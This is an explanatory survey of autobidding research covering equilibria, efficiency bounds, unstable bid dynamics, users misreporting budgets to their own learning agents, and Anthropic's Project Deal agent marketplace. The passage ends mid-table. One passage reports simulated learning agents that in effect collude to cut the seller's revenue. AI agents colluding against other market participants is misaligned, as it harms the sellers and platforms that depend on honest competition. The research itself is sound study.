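When someone searches for "Android phone" on a shopping site, one phone maker may win several sponsored positions with different models. Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to such auctions in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*. They proved that an equilibrium always exists and that the price of anarchy is exactly 2 under both generalized second-price and VCG pricing.

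The generalized second-price result is finite because the model assumes that each bidder bids the same multiple of its value on every product, and that this multiple is at least one. Every bid is then at or above the product's value to the bidder, which rules out the 50-cent bid in the example above.

They use the same inequality, that value won plus payments is at least the best achievable value, but it is harder to prove here. In their auctions, an advertiser's own products don't affect each other's prices. If a phone maker's second-best model displaced its best one, the best one's bid would not count towards the price. Uniform bidding prevents this because it multiplies all of an advertiser's values by the same number, which keeps its products in order. Any product that wrongly wins a position must therefore displace another advertiser's product, whose bid does help set the price.

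Their worst case is the two-slot example on a larger scale. Suppose there are ten equally good positions. One retailer has a bestseller worth $10 and nine products worth a cent each, and its rival has ten products worth $1 each. The first retailer bids 101 times its values, so it offers $1.01 for each of its one-cent products and takes all ten positions at $1 apiece. It pays $10 for $10.09 of value. The best allocation would have given one position to the bestseller and nine to the rival, for a total value of $19.

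### Finding a good equilibrium

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that computing a good equilibrium is NP-hard for second-price auctions. If a market has both good and bad equilibria, a platform may therefore be unable to find a good one and steer the software towards it. NP-hard means that a fast method that worked in every market would also solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Even deciding whether a market has any equilibrium that achieves 51% of the best possible value is NP-hard, although every equilibrium achieves at least 50%.

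The proof builds the two-slot example into a puzzle with many constraints, where the question is whether some solution satisfies them all. Each constraint gets its own pair of slots, like A and B, and its own pair of bidders.

If a solution satisfies the constraint, other bidders drive up the price of the first slot, so its buyer cannot also take the second. If the solution violates the constraint, the first slot costs almost nothing and its buyer takes both. An equilibrium with nearly all the value exists only if some solution satisfies nearly every constraint. When every solution violates almost all of them, every equilibrium loses about half the value.

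In these markets, it is easy to find an equilibrium but hard to find a good one. In other markets, finding any equilibrium can be hard. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Hansen, Li and Nie that computing even an approximate equilibrium is hard in general for sponsored shopping with generalized second-price pricing.

Their own result is more encouraging. If the number of advertisers or the number of positions is fixed, the time needed to compute an exact equilibrium grows only as a power of the number of products. But the power is very large, at least 27 in their bound for three advertisers. The method also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium it finds is a good one.

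These results rule out a general method that is both fast and reliable, unless the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. They are worst-case results, so they don't show that real ad markets are hard to steer.

### How often value is lost, and who loses it

Anagnostides and colleagues call a factor of 2 "hardly reassuring" in an industry where worldwide spending passed $1 trillion in 2024. That factor is a weak guarantee, not an estimate of how much real markets waste.

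The two-slot example depends on an advertiser getting something valuable almost for free and using the resulting room to overpay elsewhere. Stronger competition for slot A reduces the loss. Suppose slot B stands for 100 small slots, each worth $1 to advertiser 2 and 10 cents to advertiser 1. Each one that advertiser 1 buys for $1 uses up 90 cents of its room. Advertiser 1 can afford all 100 if slot A is free, 50 if slot A costs $55, and none if it costs $100. The loss in a real market therefore depends on how uneven the competition is, which the price of anarchy doesn't measure.

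Worst cases can even rank auctions in the wrong order. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) simulated autobidders and found that first-price auctions had the highest welfare and profit, followed by generalized second-price auctions and then VCG. But in the worst case, when software may choose any bids, generalized second-price auctions are by far the worst of the three. The auction data were synthetic, so the simulated ranking may not hold for a particular platform.

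The bound also assumes the advertisers' instructions are fixed. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) studies the *meta-game*, in which advertisers choose their instructions strategically and the software then bids. If they can set budgets, any equilibrium in which they don't randomize still achieves at least half of the best liquid welfare. But the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers if they can state only a value per click or a return target, so almost all of the value could be lost when there are many advertisers.

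Liquid welfare doesn't depend on how the parties divide the gain, so even a perfect ratio of 1 can leave an advertiser with very little. In the two-slot example, suppose advertiser 2 bids $120 for slot B and advertiser 1 bids 9.5 times its values, or $95. Advertiser 2 wins the slot for $95. This is an equilibrium and wastes nothing, but advertiser 2 makes only $5. If advertiser 1 bids its values instead, the slots go to the same advertisers and advertiser 2 makes $90.

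Aggarwal and colleagues note in their survey that if every advertiser ends up exactly at one of its limits, liquid welfare equals the seller's revenue. A guarantee that half of the liquid welfare is preserved then also applies to the seller's revenue. In that case, the advertisers profit only if what they win is worth more to them than their budgets and targets imply.

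## More capable bidding software and lower total value in first-price auctions

In first-price auctions, autobidders that bid uniformly produce the best possible total value when advertisers set only return-on-spend limits. If the software can choose a separate bid for every slot, up to half of that value can disappear. Yet each advertiser does better with the more flexible software if its rivals' bids stay the same. *Autobidder's Dilemma* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose what is better for them and both end up worse off.

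### How one bidder's gain lowers the total

Uniform bidding works well here because the winner pays its own bid. Suppose again that every advertiser requires at least $1 of value per $1 spent. An advertiser that bids 1.2 times its values pays $1.20 for each dollar of value it wins, which breaks its limit. One that bids 0.8 times its values can raise its bids to its full values and stay within its limit, and it will do so if that wins it anything more. Every slot therefore goes to the advertiser that values it most.

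The two slots in the previous section's example are now sold in first-price auctions. Slot A is worth $100 to advertiser 1 and nothing to advertiser 2. Slot B is worth $10 to advertiser 1 and $100 to advertiser 2.

| | Advertiser 1 bids uniformly | Advertiser 1 bids separately |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1's bids for A and B | $100 and $10 | $1 and $101 |
| Advertiser 2's bid for B | $100 | $100 |
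| Value to advertiser 1 | $100 | $110 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | $100 | $0 |
| Total value | $200 | $110 |
| Seller's revenue | $200 | $102 |

With uniform bids, advertiser 1 would have to bid more than ten times its values to win slot B, and would then pay over $1,000 for slot A. The more capable software avoids this in three steps:

1. Nobody else wants slot A, so it cuts that bid to $1 and saves $99.
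2. It bids $101 for slot B, which is $91 more than the slot is worth to advertiser 1.
3. It pays $102 in total for $110 of value, which is within the limit.

Advertiser 2 would have to pay more than $101 to win the slot back, which its limit does not allow. The new bids are therefore an equilibrium.

In a second-price auction the extra freedom makes no difference. Advertiser 1 can bid 11 times its values without raising the price it pays for slot A, so uniform bidding is already enough to win slot B.

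The seller bears most of the cost in this example. Advertiser 2 had been paying $100 for a slot worth $100, so losing the slot doesn't reduce its profit. But if the slot actually earned advertiser 2 $150, and its limit was stricter than necessary, it has lost $50 in profit.

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is also loose, because advertiser 1 ends up better off. A second upgrade can sometimes restore the lost value. Suppose there is also a slot C, worth $100 to advertiser 2 and nothing to advertiser 1. If advertiser 2 had equally flexible software, it could bid $1 for slot C and $112 for slot B. It would pay $113 for $200 of value, and advertiser 1 could no longer afford slot B. Total value would return to its maximum of $300.

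### Software with limited freedom

Real software can fall between using one multiple for everything and choosing a separate bid for every auction. Deng and colleagues model this by dividing the market into slices, such as different ad exchanges, and having the software choose one multiple per slice. A slice is balanced if the bidders would win similar shares of its value in the best allocation.

They combine the balance of all the slices into a single number t, which runs from 2/5 when every slice is perfectly balanced to 1 in the least balanced markets. In the worst case, an equilibrium achieves exactly

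1 − t/2

of the best total value. The guarantee is therefore 80% at best and 50% at worst. With only one slice, bidding is uniform and the guarantee is 100%, so even a small step away from uniform bidding can be costly. Dividing a slice further never lowers t.

Balance helps because it makes taking other advertisers' slots expensive. Suppose slot B shares a slice with another slot that is worth $50 to advertiser 1. To bid $101 for slot B, advertiser 1 needs a multiple of 10.1, so it would also bid $505 for the $50 slot, and its savings on slot A can't cover the overpayment.

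The theorem assumes that software bids at least its advertiser's value in a slice until it has won every slot there that the advertiser values most. Deng and colleagues set out to explain a simulation in an earlier paper, *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*, and ran no experiments themselves. Each of the simulation's 100 runs had 100 advertisers and a million searches, with up to 15 advertisers competing for four positions on each search. The bidding software adjusted its bids over 25 rounds. The simulation compared uniform bidding with three increasingly fine divisions of the market.

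| Change in total value from uniform bidding | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | −0.22% | −0.55% | −1.02% |
| Generalized second-price | −0.05% | −0.18% | −0.35% |
| VCG | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Total value fell, as the theory predicts, but only by about 1%, far below the worst-case loss of 50%. Even at the finest division, first-price auctions produced 3.9% more value than generalized second-price auctions, and VCG produced 2.3% less. These results give a platform little reason to abandon first-price auctions when its advertisers' software improves.

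### Budgets can reverse the result

When advertisers also have budgets, uniform bidding can lose more value than freer bidding. In *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints*, Liaw, Mehta and Zhu (2023) compared the worst equilibrium with the best allocation that gives each slot to a single advertiser. They found that freer bidding in first-price auctions still loses at most half of the liquid welfare, while uniform bidding among n advertisers can lose all but about 1/n of it.

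Their example, with round numbers, has eleven advertisers, one large slot and ten small ones. Advertiser 1 has no budget limit and values the large slot at $101 and each small slot at $2. Each of the other ten has a budget of $100, values the large slot at $10,000, and values a different small slot at $100.

Advertiser 1 bids its values. None of the others can afford to beat $101 for the large slot, so with uniform bidding they must bid only about 1% of their values on every slot. That is about $1 for a small slot, and advertiser 1 bids $2, so advertiser 1 wins everything, for a total of $121. If the others could bid separately on each slot, each could bid $4 for its own small slot without competing for the large one, and the total would be $1,101.

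The problem does not depend on a slot worth a hundred times an advertiser's budget, which is unrealistic. If the large slot were instead 10,000 identical clicks, each worth $1 to any of the ten advertisers, all the clicks would become winnable at the same multiple, and an advertiser that bid at that multiple would again exceed its budget. If prices varied from click to click, the software could raise its multiple gradually and buy only as many clicks as it could afford.

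The worst-case figures depend on both the auction and the limits. As prices of anarchy, they are:

| Auction and limits | Uniform bidding | Separate bids |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, return limit only | 1 | 2 |
| First-price, return limit and budget | n | 2 |
| Second-price, return limit only | 2 | 2 |

The second row depends on the benchmark. If the best allocation is allowed to split a slot among advertisers by lottery, the figure for separate bids rises to n as well. It falls back to 2 if no advertiser values any slot at more than its whole budget.

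More capable software is therefore not harmful in itself. In the two-slot example, it let advertiser 1 use its savings to take a rival's slot. Among the eleven advertisers, it let those with small budgets compete for slots they could afford. The loss is also not limited to first-price auctions. *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (2022) proved that every auction without a random element has a price of anarchy of at least 2 when software can bid freely.

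### Whether the bids ever settle

These figures all describe equilibria, which real software may never reach. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies software that raises its multiple while it has room under its return limit and lowers it while it is over the limit, adjusting faster when the gap is larger.

They proved that with uniform bidding in first-price auctions, this rule always leads to bids equal to values, assuming that each auction is a tiny part of the market. In second-price auctions, by contrast, even an equilibrium with the highest possible total value can be unstable. Suppose slot A is worth $2 to advertiser 1 and $1 to advertiser 2, and slot B is worth the reverse. If both bid twice their values, each wins its preferred slot for $2. This is an equilibrium with the highest possible total value, $4, but it breaks down if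 the advertisers' bid multiples differ even slightly.

If advertiser 1's multiple is slightly higher, advertiser 2 pays more for slot B than advertiser 1 pays for slot A. Advertiser 1 then has more room under its limit, so the gap between the multiples grows. In the end advertiser 1 wins both slots, paying $3 for $3 of value, and advertiser 2 gets nothing. If advertiser 2 had started higher, it would have won both. Each of the two lasting outcomes wastes a quarter of the achievable value, and which advertiser is shut out depends only on the starting bids.

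With two bidders, the bids settle, but with three they may not. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated three bidders in a ring, where each bidder sets the price of the next one's favourite slot. When bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 pays more and has to cut back. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its bids, which makes bidder 1's favourite slot more expensive. Bidder 1 then has to cut back, which reverses each of these changes, and the cycle repeats forever. Five bidders in a ring also cycle, while four settle with high and low bids alternating around the ring.

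*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* shows that the same rule can reproduce, to any desired accuracy, the behaviour of a chaotic electronic circuit. In such a market, a tiny error in measuring today's bids grows exponentially, so nobody can forecast the bids far ahead. The construction needs carefully designed slots and reserve prices, but when the software adjusts its bids in large steps, two bidders and two slots are enough for chaos.

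An advertiser might not notice any of this from its reports. Paes Leme and colleagues show that the average return still approaches the target over time, as long as the multiples stay within some range. A florist in a cycling market could have both expensive and cheap weeks and still see an average return that matches its target at the end of the year.

Changing the auction rule can stop bids from cycling. In one simulated market, Paes Leme and colleagues charged winners a blend of their own bid and the highest losing bid. Bids settled once the winner's own bid made up more than about 15% of the price. But both this result and the stability of first-price auctions assume uniform bidding, which is not always the best strategy when winners pay their own bids. An advertiser that switches to more flexible software may therefore make the market less stable as well as reduce its total value.

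### Guarantees that don't need an equilibrium

Some guarantees hold even if the bids never settle. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied software for advertisers with budgets but no return limit. After each auction, the software lowers its bids if it has spent more than its budget allows per auction, and raises them if it has spent less. It never bids more than a slot is worth.

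If every advertiser uses this rule, the market achieves at least half of the best expected liquid welfare, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many auctions. The guarantee holds for first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions.

When the software bids a slot's full value and loses, another bidder's payment covers the lost value, as in the earlier proof for second-price auctions. When it bids less, that is because it has recently been spending its budget at the planned rate or faster. Over time, that spending accounts for the advertiser's share of liquid welfare, regardless of how the bids changed along the way.

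*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extended the guarantee to advertisers with both a budget and a return limit. The software keeps one multiple for each limit and bids with the lower of the two. After each auction it updates both, so that each records exactly how much room remains under its limit. The software therefore never breaks either limit, and the market again achieves at least half of the best expected liquid welfare in first- and second-price auctions. In the paper's simulations, the bids did not always settle, but the software performed well either way.

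Lucier and colleagues assume that every advertiser runs the same algorithm. That is plausible when the platform supplies the software, but less so when advertisers buy it from competing firms. The December 2025 version of Gaitonde and colleagues' paper relaxes the assumption for budgets, allowing advertisers to mix several related algorithms. Extending the result to a bidder trained in an entirely different way would still require a separate proof.

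Good results for each advertiser do not guarantee high liquid welfare. Gaitonde and colleagues give an example in which every advertiser's software does almost as well as the best fixed multiple would have done in hindsight, yet the market achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible liquid welfare. They found a milder conflict in simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform. When all the bidders switched from the simpler rule to Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, each came closer to its best fixed multiple, but total liquid welfare fell.

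## Why users can gain by misinforming their own agents

Most of the results so far take advertisers' instructions as given, but advertisers choose those instructions and can sometimes gain by misinforming the software. In an example from Alimohammadi and colleagues, an advertiser with a budget of $20 tells its autobidder that its budget is $10. It wins 71% more value and spends about half as much than if it had reported the full $20.

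The autobidder faithfully bids as well as it can with whatever budget the advertiser reports. But understating the budget changes its bids, and rivals' software responds to the new bids. That response can help the advertiser more than the smaller budget hurts it, so honestly instructing a faithful agent is not always best for the principal.

### The meta-game

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, describe a game with two levels. On the lower level, software agents play the same game against each other many times, such as an auction that repeats all day. On the upper level, the *meta-game*, each user decides what to report to its own agent before play starts. Let s_i be the truth about user i, such as what a click is worth to it, and let p_i be what the user reports. If a^t stands for all the agents' actions in round t, and there are T rounds, user i's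 payoff is

U_i = (1/T) × the sum over all rounds of u_i(s_i, a^t).

The agent maximizes the same kind of payoff, but calculates it from the reported p_i instead of the true s_i. The report affects the user only by changing what the agents do. Kolumbus and Nisan call the game manipulation-free if honest reporting by every user is an equilibrium of the meta-game.

The users' agents learn from experience. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by taking the best fixed action in hindsight in every round, with the other agents' actions unchanged. A *regret-minimizing* agent learns so that its average regret per round approaches zero. One standard method, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight and picks bids at random in proportion to their weights. After each auction, it raises the weights of bids that would have done well.

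Regret, as a measure of success, treats the rivals' past actions as fixed, even though the rivals might have learned to act differently if the agent had. A user who understands how the agents learn can take these reactions into account.

### Exaggerating in a second-price auction

Suppose two users bid for the same kind of item in a long series of second-price auctions. The item is worth $1 to the first user and 50 cents to the second. Their agents maximize profit and never bid more than the value their user reports. If both agents always bid $1 and 50 cents respectively, the first user would win every auction and pay 50 cents each time. In simulations for a companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), the first user's agent won almost every time but paid about 27 cents on average.

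The price is low because the losing agent stops learning. The stronger agent soon learns that any bid above 50 cents wins. These bids all earn the same because the rival's bid sets the price, so the stronger agent keeps choosing among them at random. From then on, the weaker agent earns nothing whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding anywhere between zero and 50 cents. Evenly spread bids would average 25 cents. The actual average is slightly higher because the weaker agent won a few early auctions with its higher bids, and those bids kept the extra weight they gained.

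Now suppose the item is really worth 40 cents to the first user. If that user tells their agent the truth, they lose every auction to the rival, who values the item at 50 cents. If they tell their agent that the item is worth $1, they win every time at about 27 cents and gain about 13 cents per auction, even though the rival values the item more.

The rival can't profitably respond with a bigger exaggeration. To win regularly against an agent that bids anywhere up to $1, the rival would have to pay at least 50 cents on average, which is all the item is worth to it. But the first user gains by exaggerating even more, because the price it pays then falls towards half the rival's reported value.

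The result depends on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast it with earlier research in which the agents do learn to bid their true values, after all of them have bid at random for a long time. They also expect sellers to lose less revenue in markets with many advertisers than in their two-bidder simulations.

### Why first-price auctions reward honesty here

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so its agent has a reason to try lower bids. When it bids too low, the rival's agent starts winning and learns which bids are worth making. Competition then pushes the price up to about the lower of the two reported values. A user with a value of 40 cents who exaggerated enough to beat the 50-cent rival would pay about 50 cents and lose money. Understating wouldn't lower the price for a user who is winning, because the price depends on the rival's report.

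People who bid in person are usually advised to bid honestly in a second-price auction and to bid below their true value in a first-price one. This advice is reversed for people who bid through a learning agent, who may gain by lying to the agent in a second-price auction but should be honest with it in a first-price one.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two agents whose bids settle into a stable long-run pattern. The agents must also be *mean-based*, which means they rarely choose bids that have clearly done worse than others so far. Low regret alone would not be enough, because it allows patterns that mean-based agents can't settle into. For example, suppose the item is worth $1 to both users, and their agents always submit identical bids, rotating through 0, 46, 64 and 73 cents. If ties are broken at random, each agent earns about 27.1 cents per auction. No fixed bid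 would have earned more than 27 cents against the same rival bids, so neither agent has any regret. Yet the seller collects only about 46 cents on average, when competition should have brought in nearly $1.

### When both users misreport

If one user can gain by lying, the others may do the same. Kolumbus and Nisan work this out for two firms that make the same product and let agents decide how much to produce, a model that economists call Cournot competition. If the firms produce q1 and q2, the market price is 1 − q1 − q2. Each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. When the firms report costs of x1 and x2 to their agents, and both remain in the market, firm 1's agent settles on

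q1 = (1 + x2 − 2x1)/3,

and firm 2's agent follows the same formula with the reports swapped.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Reporting a cost of 3/8 is firm 1's best reply to an honest rival. Firm 1's agent then produces more, and firm 2's agent responds by producing less. Firm 1's gain comes entirely from this response. If firm 2 had kept producing 1/6, firm 1's false report would have earned it about 0.024, less than the 1/36 (about 0.028) it earns by reporting honestly.

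But firm 2 can misreport too. The meta-game reaches equilibrium when both report 2/5, and each then earns 28% less than if both had been honest. A firm that reported truthfully while its rival still reported 2/5 would earn about 0.018 instead of 0.020. Buyers benefit because output is 20% higher and the price is 10% lower than under honest reports. When costs differ enough, the cheaper producer can report such a low cost that its rival leaves the market, and can then earn more than under honest reports.

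Misreporting can also help both users. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two players, Row and Column, who each have two options. The payoffs below reproduce its results, with Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Row's agent always earns 1 more by playing bottom, so it learns to do that. Column's agent then learns to play left, and both users get 2. Both would prefer top right, but Column's agent gains nothing by playing right while Row's plays bottom.

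Row can tell its agent that the top-left outcome is worth 5 instead of 1. The agent then has a reason to play top whenever Column's agent plays left often enough. In the long run, Row's agent plays top half the time, Column's agent plays right three quarters of the time, and Row's true average payoff rises to 3. If Row exaggerates much more, and Column tells its agent that top left is worth just under 4 instead of 3, the agents play top right almost all the time, giving Row close to 3 and Column close to 4.

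In other games, the gains from misreporting disappear when both users do it. In matching pennies, one player wants both to make the same choice and the other wants them to differ. In lopsided versions of this game, each user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but at the equilibrium of the meta-game they earn exactly what they would have earned if both had been honest.

Sometimes the misreporting comes at the seller's expense. Kolumbus and Nisan studied a first-price auction for two ad slots, where the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one. Suppose the top slot is worth $1 to each of two users and the bottom slot 50 cents, so each auction has $1.50 of value to divide. When both users report honestly, their agents' bids climb together from zero to about 50 cents, then drop back to zero and climb again. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one user reports the highest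 value it can and the other reports about 54 cents.

| Share of each auction's value | Honest reports | Equilibrium of the meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| User who exaggerates | 52 cents | 83 cents |
| Other user | 52 cents | 50 cents |
| Seller | 46 cents | 17 cents |

The seller's share of the value drops from 31% to 11%, and the users keep the rest. The second user's agent mostly bids zero and gets the bottom slot almost for free, while the first user's agent gets the top slot for about 17 cents. The agents have in effect colluded, but only the user who exaggerates gains from it. Each user would like to be the one who exaggerates, but if both report very high values, both lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan derived these figures from a formula that closely fits their simulations, but have not proved that the agents must behave this way.

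### A smaller budget that wins more

Advertisers usually give real autobidders a budget or a target instead of a value per click. In the example from Alimohammadi and colleagues, two advertisers compete for four search queries in second-price auctions. Both use value maximizers that bid uniformly and never bid more than a query is worth.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
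| Value to advertiser 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

Advertiser 1 has a budget of $20, and advertiser 2 has $49.

| | Advertiser 1 reports $20 | Advertiser 1 reports $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 bids | 0.70 × value | 1.00 × value |
| Advertiser 2 bids | 0.91 × value | 0.217 × value |
| Advertiser 1 wins | Queries 1 and 2 | Queries 1, 2 and 3 |
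| Value to advertiser 1 | $42.10 | $72.10 |
| Advertiser 1 pays | $19.11 | $10.00 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | $125 | $100 |
| Advertiser 2 pays | $35 | $20 |

The first outcome cannot survive the smaller budget:

1. To keep queries 1 and 2 for $10, advertiser 1 needs advertiser 2 to bid less than half its values.
2. Advertiser 2 would then bid less than $12 for query 3, and would win it only if advertiser 1 bid less than 40% of its own values.
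3. With advertiser 1 bidding that low, advertiser 2 could afford query 2 as well, so its agent would raise its bids and take it.

In the second outcome, advertiser 1's agent bids its full values. Queries 3 and 4 would together cost advertiser 2 $50, $1 more than it has, so its agent gives up query 3 and keeps query 4, which is worth far more to advertiser 2. That agent's low bids on the other three queries then set the prices advertiser 1 pays. The seller's revenue falls from $54.11 to $30.

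The false report helps by ruling out the worse equilibrium. An honest report of $20 could have led to the same good outcome, because those bids are also an equilibrium under the larger budget. Adding query 4 would bring advertiser 1's total spending to about $32, which is still more than it can afford.

The example also depends on advertiser 2's agent keeping its bids low with $29 unspent. Advertiser 2 would win the same query for the same $20 at any multiple from just above 0.2 up to 1, but above 0.217 advertiser 1 would exceed its reported budget. Software that raises its bids whenever it has money left would not keep them that low. However, Alimohammadi and colleagues found that reporting a smaller budget can also benefit an advertiser in a model with a continuous range of tiny queries, where both advertisers spend their reported budgets in full.

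### When an advertiser can safely be honest

Alimohammadi and colleagues call an auction *auto-bidding incentive compatible* if no advertiser can gain by misreporting its budget or target, once all the bidding software has readjusted. Neither first-price nor second-price auctions meet this standard when the software can bid freely. Nor does any truthful auction that always sells the slot, treats bidders alike and gives the same result when all bids rise in proportion.

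First-price auctions meet the standard if the software has to bid uniformly. When an advertiser reports a larger budget, every bidder's multiple rises or stays the same, and so does every price. The other advertisers can't win more than before at those prices, so the one that reported the larger budget can't end up with less. An advertiser could still get around the restriction by splitting its campaign into several with different limits.

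Misreporting is also less tempting when advertisers want the same queries. Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that when two advertisers' values are closely aligned, honest reports are best in both auctions. They conclude that the incentive to lie is weak where competition is intense on every query. The advertisers' values are less aligned in the four-query example, where query 4 is worth five times as much to advertiser 2 as to advertiser 1, and query 2 is worth half as much.

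Their standard is strict, requiring the worst equilibrium after an honest report to be at least as good as the best one after a lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, instead compare the worst equilibria after each report, as a cautious advertiser might, or the best ones, as an optimist might. They proved that on either comparison, an advertiser with a target CPA gains nothing by reporting a lower target in a second-price auction. This result holds for any number of advertisers when the software bids freely, and for two advertisers when it bids uniformly.

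This seems to contradict another example from Alimohammadi and colleagues. Advertiser 1 values three queries at 40, 30 and 20 units, and advertiser 2 values them at 10, 13 and 100. Advertiser 1 can pay up to 60 cents per unit, but if it reports that target, there is an equilibrium in which it wins only the first query. If it reports 40 cents, it always wins the first two.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the lowest sensible bid. In the example, agents bid at least $1 per unit of value, while Liaw and Zhu assume only that they bid at least their target. Under the weaker assumption, advertiser 1's agent could bid 40 cents per unit while advertiser 2's bids $2. Advertiser 1 would win nothing and couldn't afford to change that. A cautious advertiser would then have no reason to lower its target.

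Liaw and Zhu's results do not cover advertisers that have only a budget. Such an advertiser may have good reason to bid very little, so there is no natural lowest bid. Without one, every advertiser wins everything in its best equilibrium and nothing in its worst, whatever budget it reports. In the four-query example, where agents bid uniformly and never above value, a cautious advertiser would still report $10, because doing so raises the value it gets in its worst outcome from $42.10 to $72.10.

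### Choosing a budget strategically

An advertiser that cares about profit often has no true budget to report. It may have thousands of dollars in the bank and still prefer to tell its software to spend $20. Feng and colleagues study such advertisers in first-price auctions with uniform bidding.

Suppose two advertisers compete for the same batch of clicks, which is worth $100 to advertiser 1 and $50 to advertiser 2. If they state only budgets, each gets a share of the clicks in proportion to its budget. The equilibrium budgets are $22.22 and $11.11, so advertiser 1 gets two thirds of the clicks and makes a profit of $44.44. It could get more clicks by raising its budget, but that would also raise the price of the clicks it already buys. Advertiser 2 therefore keeps a third of the clicks, and the total value is $83.33 instead of the $100 it would be if advertiser 1 got them all.

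The loss can be larger in other markets, but Feng and colleagues proved that it is at most half of the best liquid welfare when advertisers choose budgets without randomizing. If advertisers randomize, or know only the probabilities of their rivals' preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter of the best liquid welfare. Liquid welfare here uses what advertisers are really willing to pay, so the bound includes losses from the gap between their instructions and their real interests.

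In the proof, an advertiser wins much less than it would in the best allocation. If prices are low, it can gain by raising its budget, so the market is not in equilibrium. If prices are high, other advertisers must be paying a lot for the clicks, and those payments account for the missing value. The argument requires that advertisers can set budgets, which protect them from unexpectedly high bills. Maximum bids and return targets don't provide this protection, so the guarantee fails when advertisers can state nothing else.

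### Strategic delegation

Economists knew long before autobidding that an agent with distorted goals can serve its principal better than one that shares the principal's goals. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can benefit from an agent whose instructions are hard to change. Someone who would sell a bicycle for $40 might send an agent who has no authority to accept less than $90. A buyer willing to pay $100 would then do better to pay $90 than to walk away. But if the buyer also sends an agent, with a firm limit of $50, there is no sale.

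In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied the idea to competing firms. In their model, each owner can reward a manager for sales as well as profit. A manager whose pay depends 80% on profit and 20% on sales revenue behaves as though each unit cost 80% of its true cost. In the two-firm example above, such a manager treats a true cost of 1/2 as 2/5, which is the false cost that both firms report in equilibrium. The owners end up with the same lower profits, for the same reason.

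The best distortion depends on how rivals respond. When firms compete on output, an aggressive manager makes the rival produce less. When they sell similar products and compete on price, an owner does better with a manager who keeps the price high, because the rival can then raise its price too. Distorted incentives then increase both firms' profits.

Strategic delegation normally works only if rivals know the agent's instructions and believe that the principal won't secretly change them. Learning agents relax this requirement. In Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, each agent learns from its rival's behaviour without seeing the rival's instructions, so a user's false report to their own agent can work as long as the user leaves it in place.

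But the user has to know a lot to choose the right lie. In the two-firm example, firm 1's best report is (2 − x2)/4, where x2 is its rival's report, so firm 1 has to guess that report well. Firm 1 also needs the rival's agent to respond. That is a safe assumption for the learning algorithms in these models, but experiments with AI negotiators have found that instructions to bargain aggressively have little effect on the outcome.

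## AI agents bargaining for people in Project Deal and in controlled experiments

Bidding software works from a few numbers, while an AI agent that bargains for someone works mostly from a conversation with the person it represents. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic set up a market for its employees in which agents running on its Claude models did all the buying and selling. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

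Anthropic also ran a secret test in which some people had a weaker agent. Those people got worse prices, and few seemed to notice.

### Four markets for the same belongings

The 69 volunteers worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person got a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

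The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat service. They bargained in ordinary language with no fixed procedure. Nobody could step in or approve a deal, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend for real use.

Four copies of the market ran at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants learned which one only after answering a survey about all four.

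This design lets us compare how different models sold the same item. One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let the buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65.

### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic estimated the average effect of having Opus instead of Haiku as an agent. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

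| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
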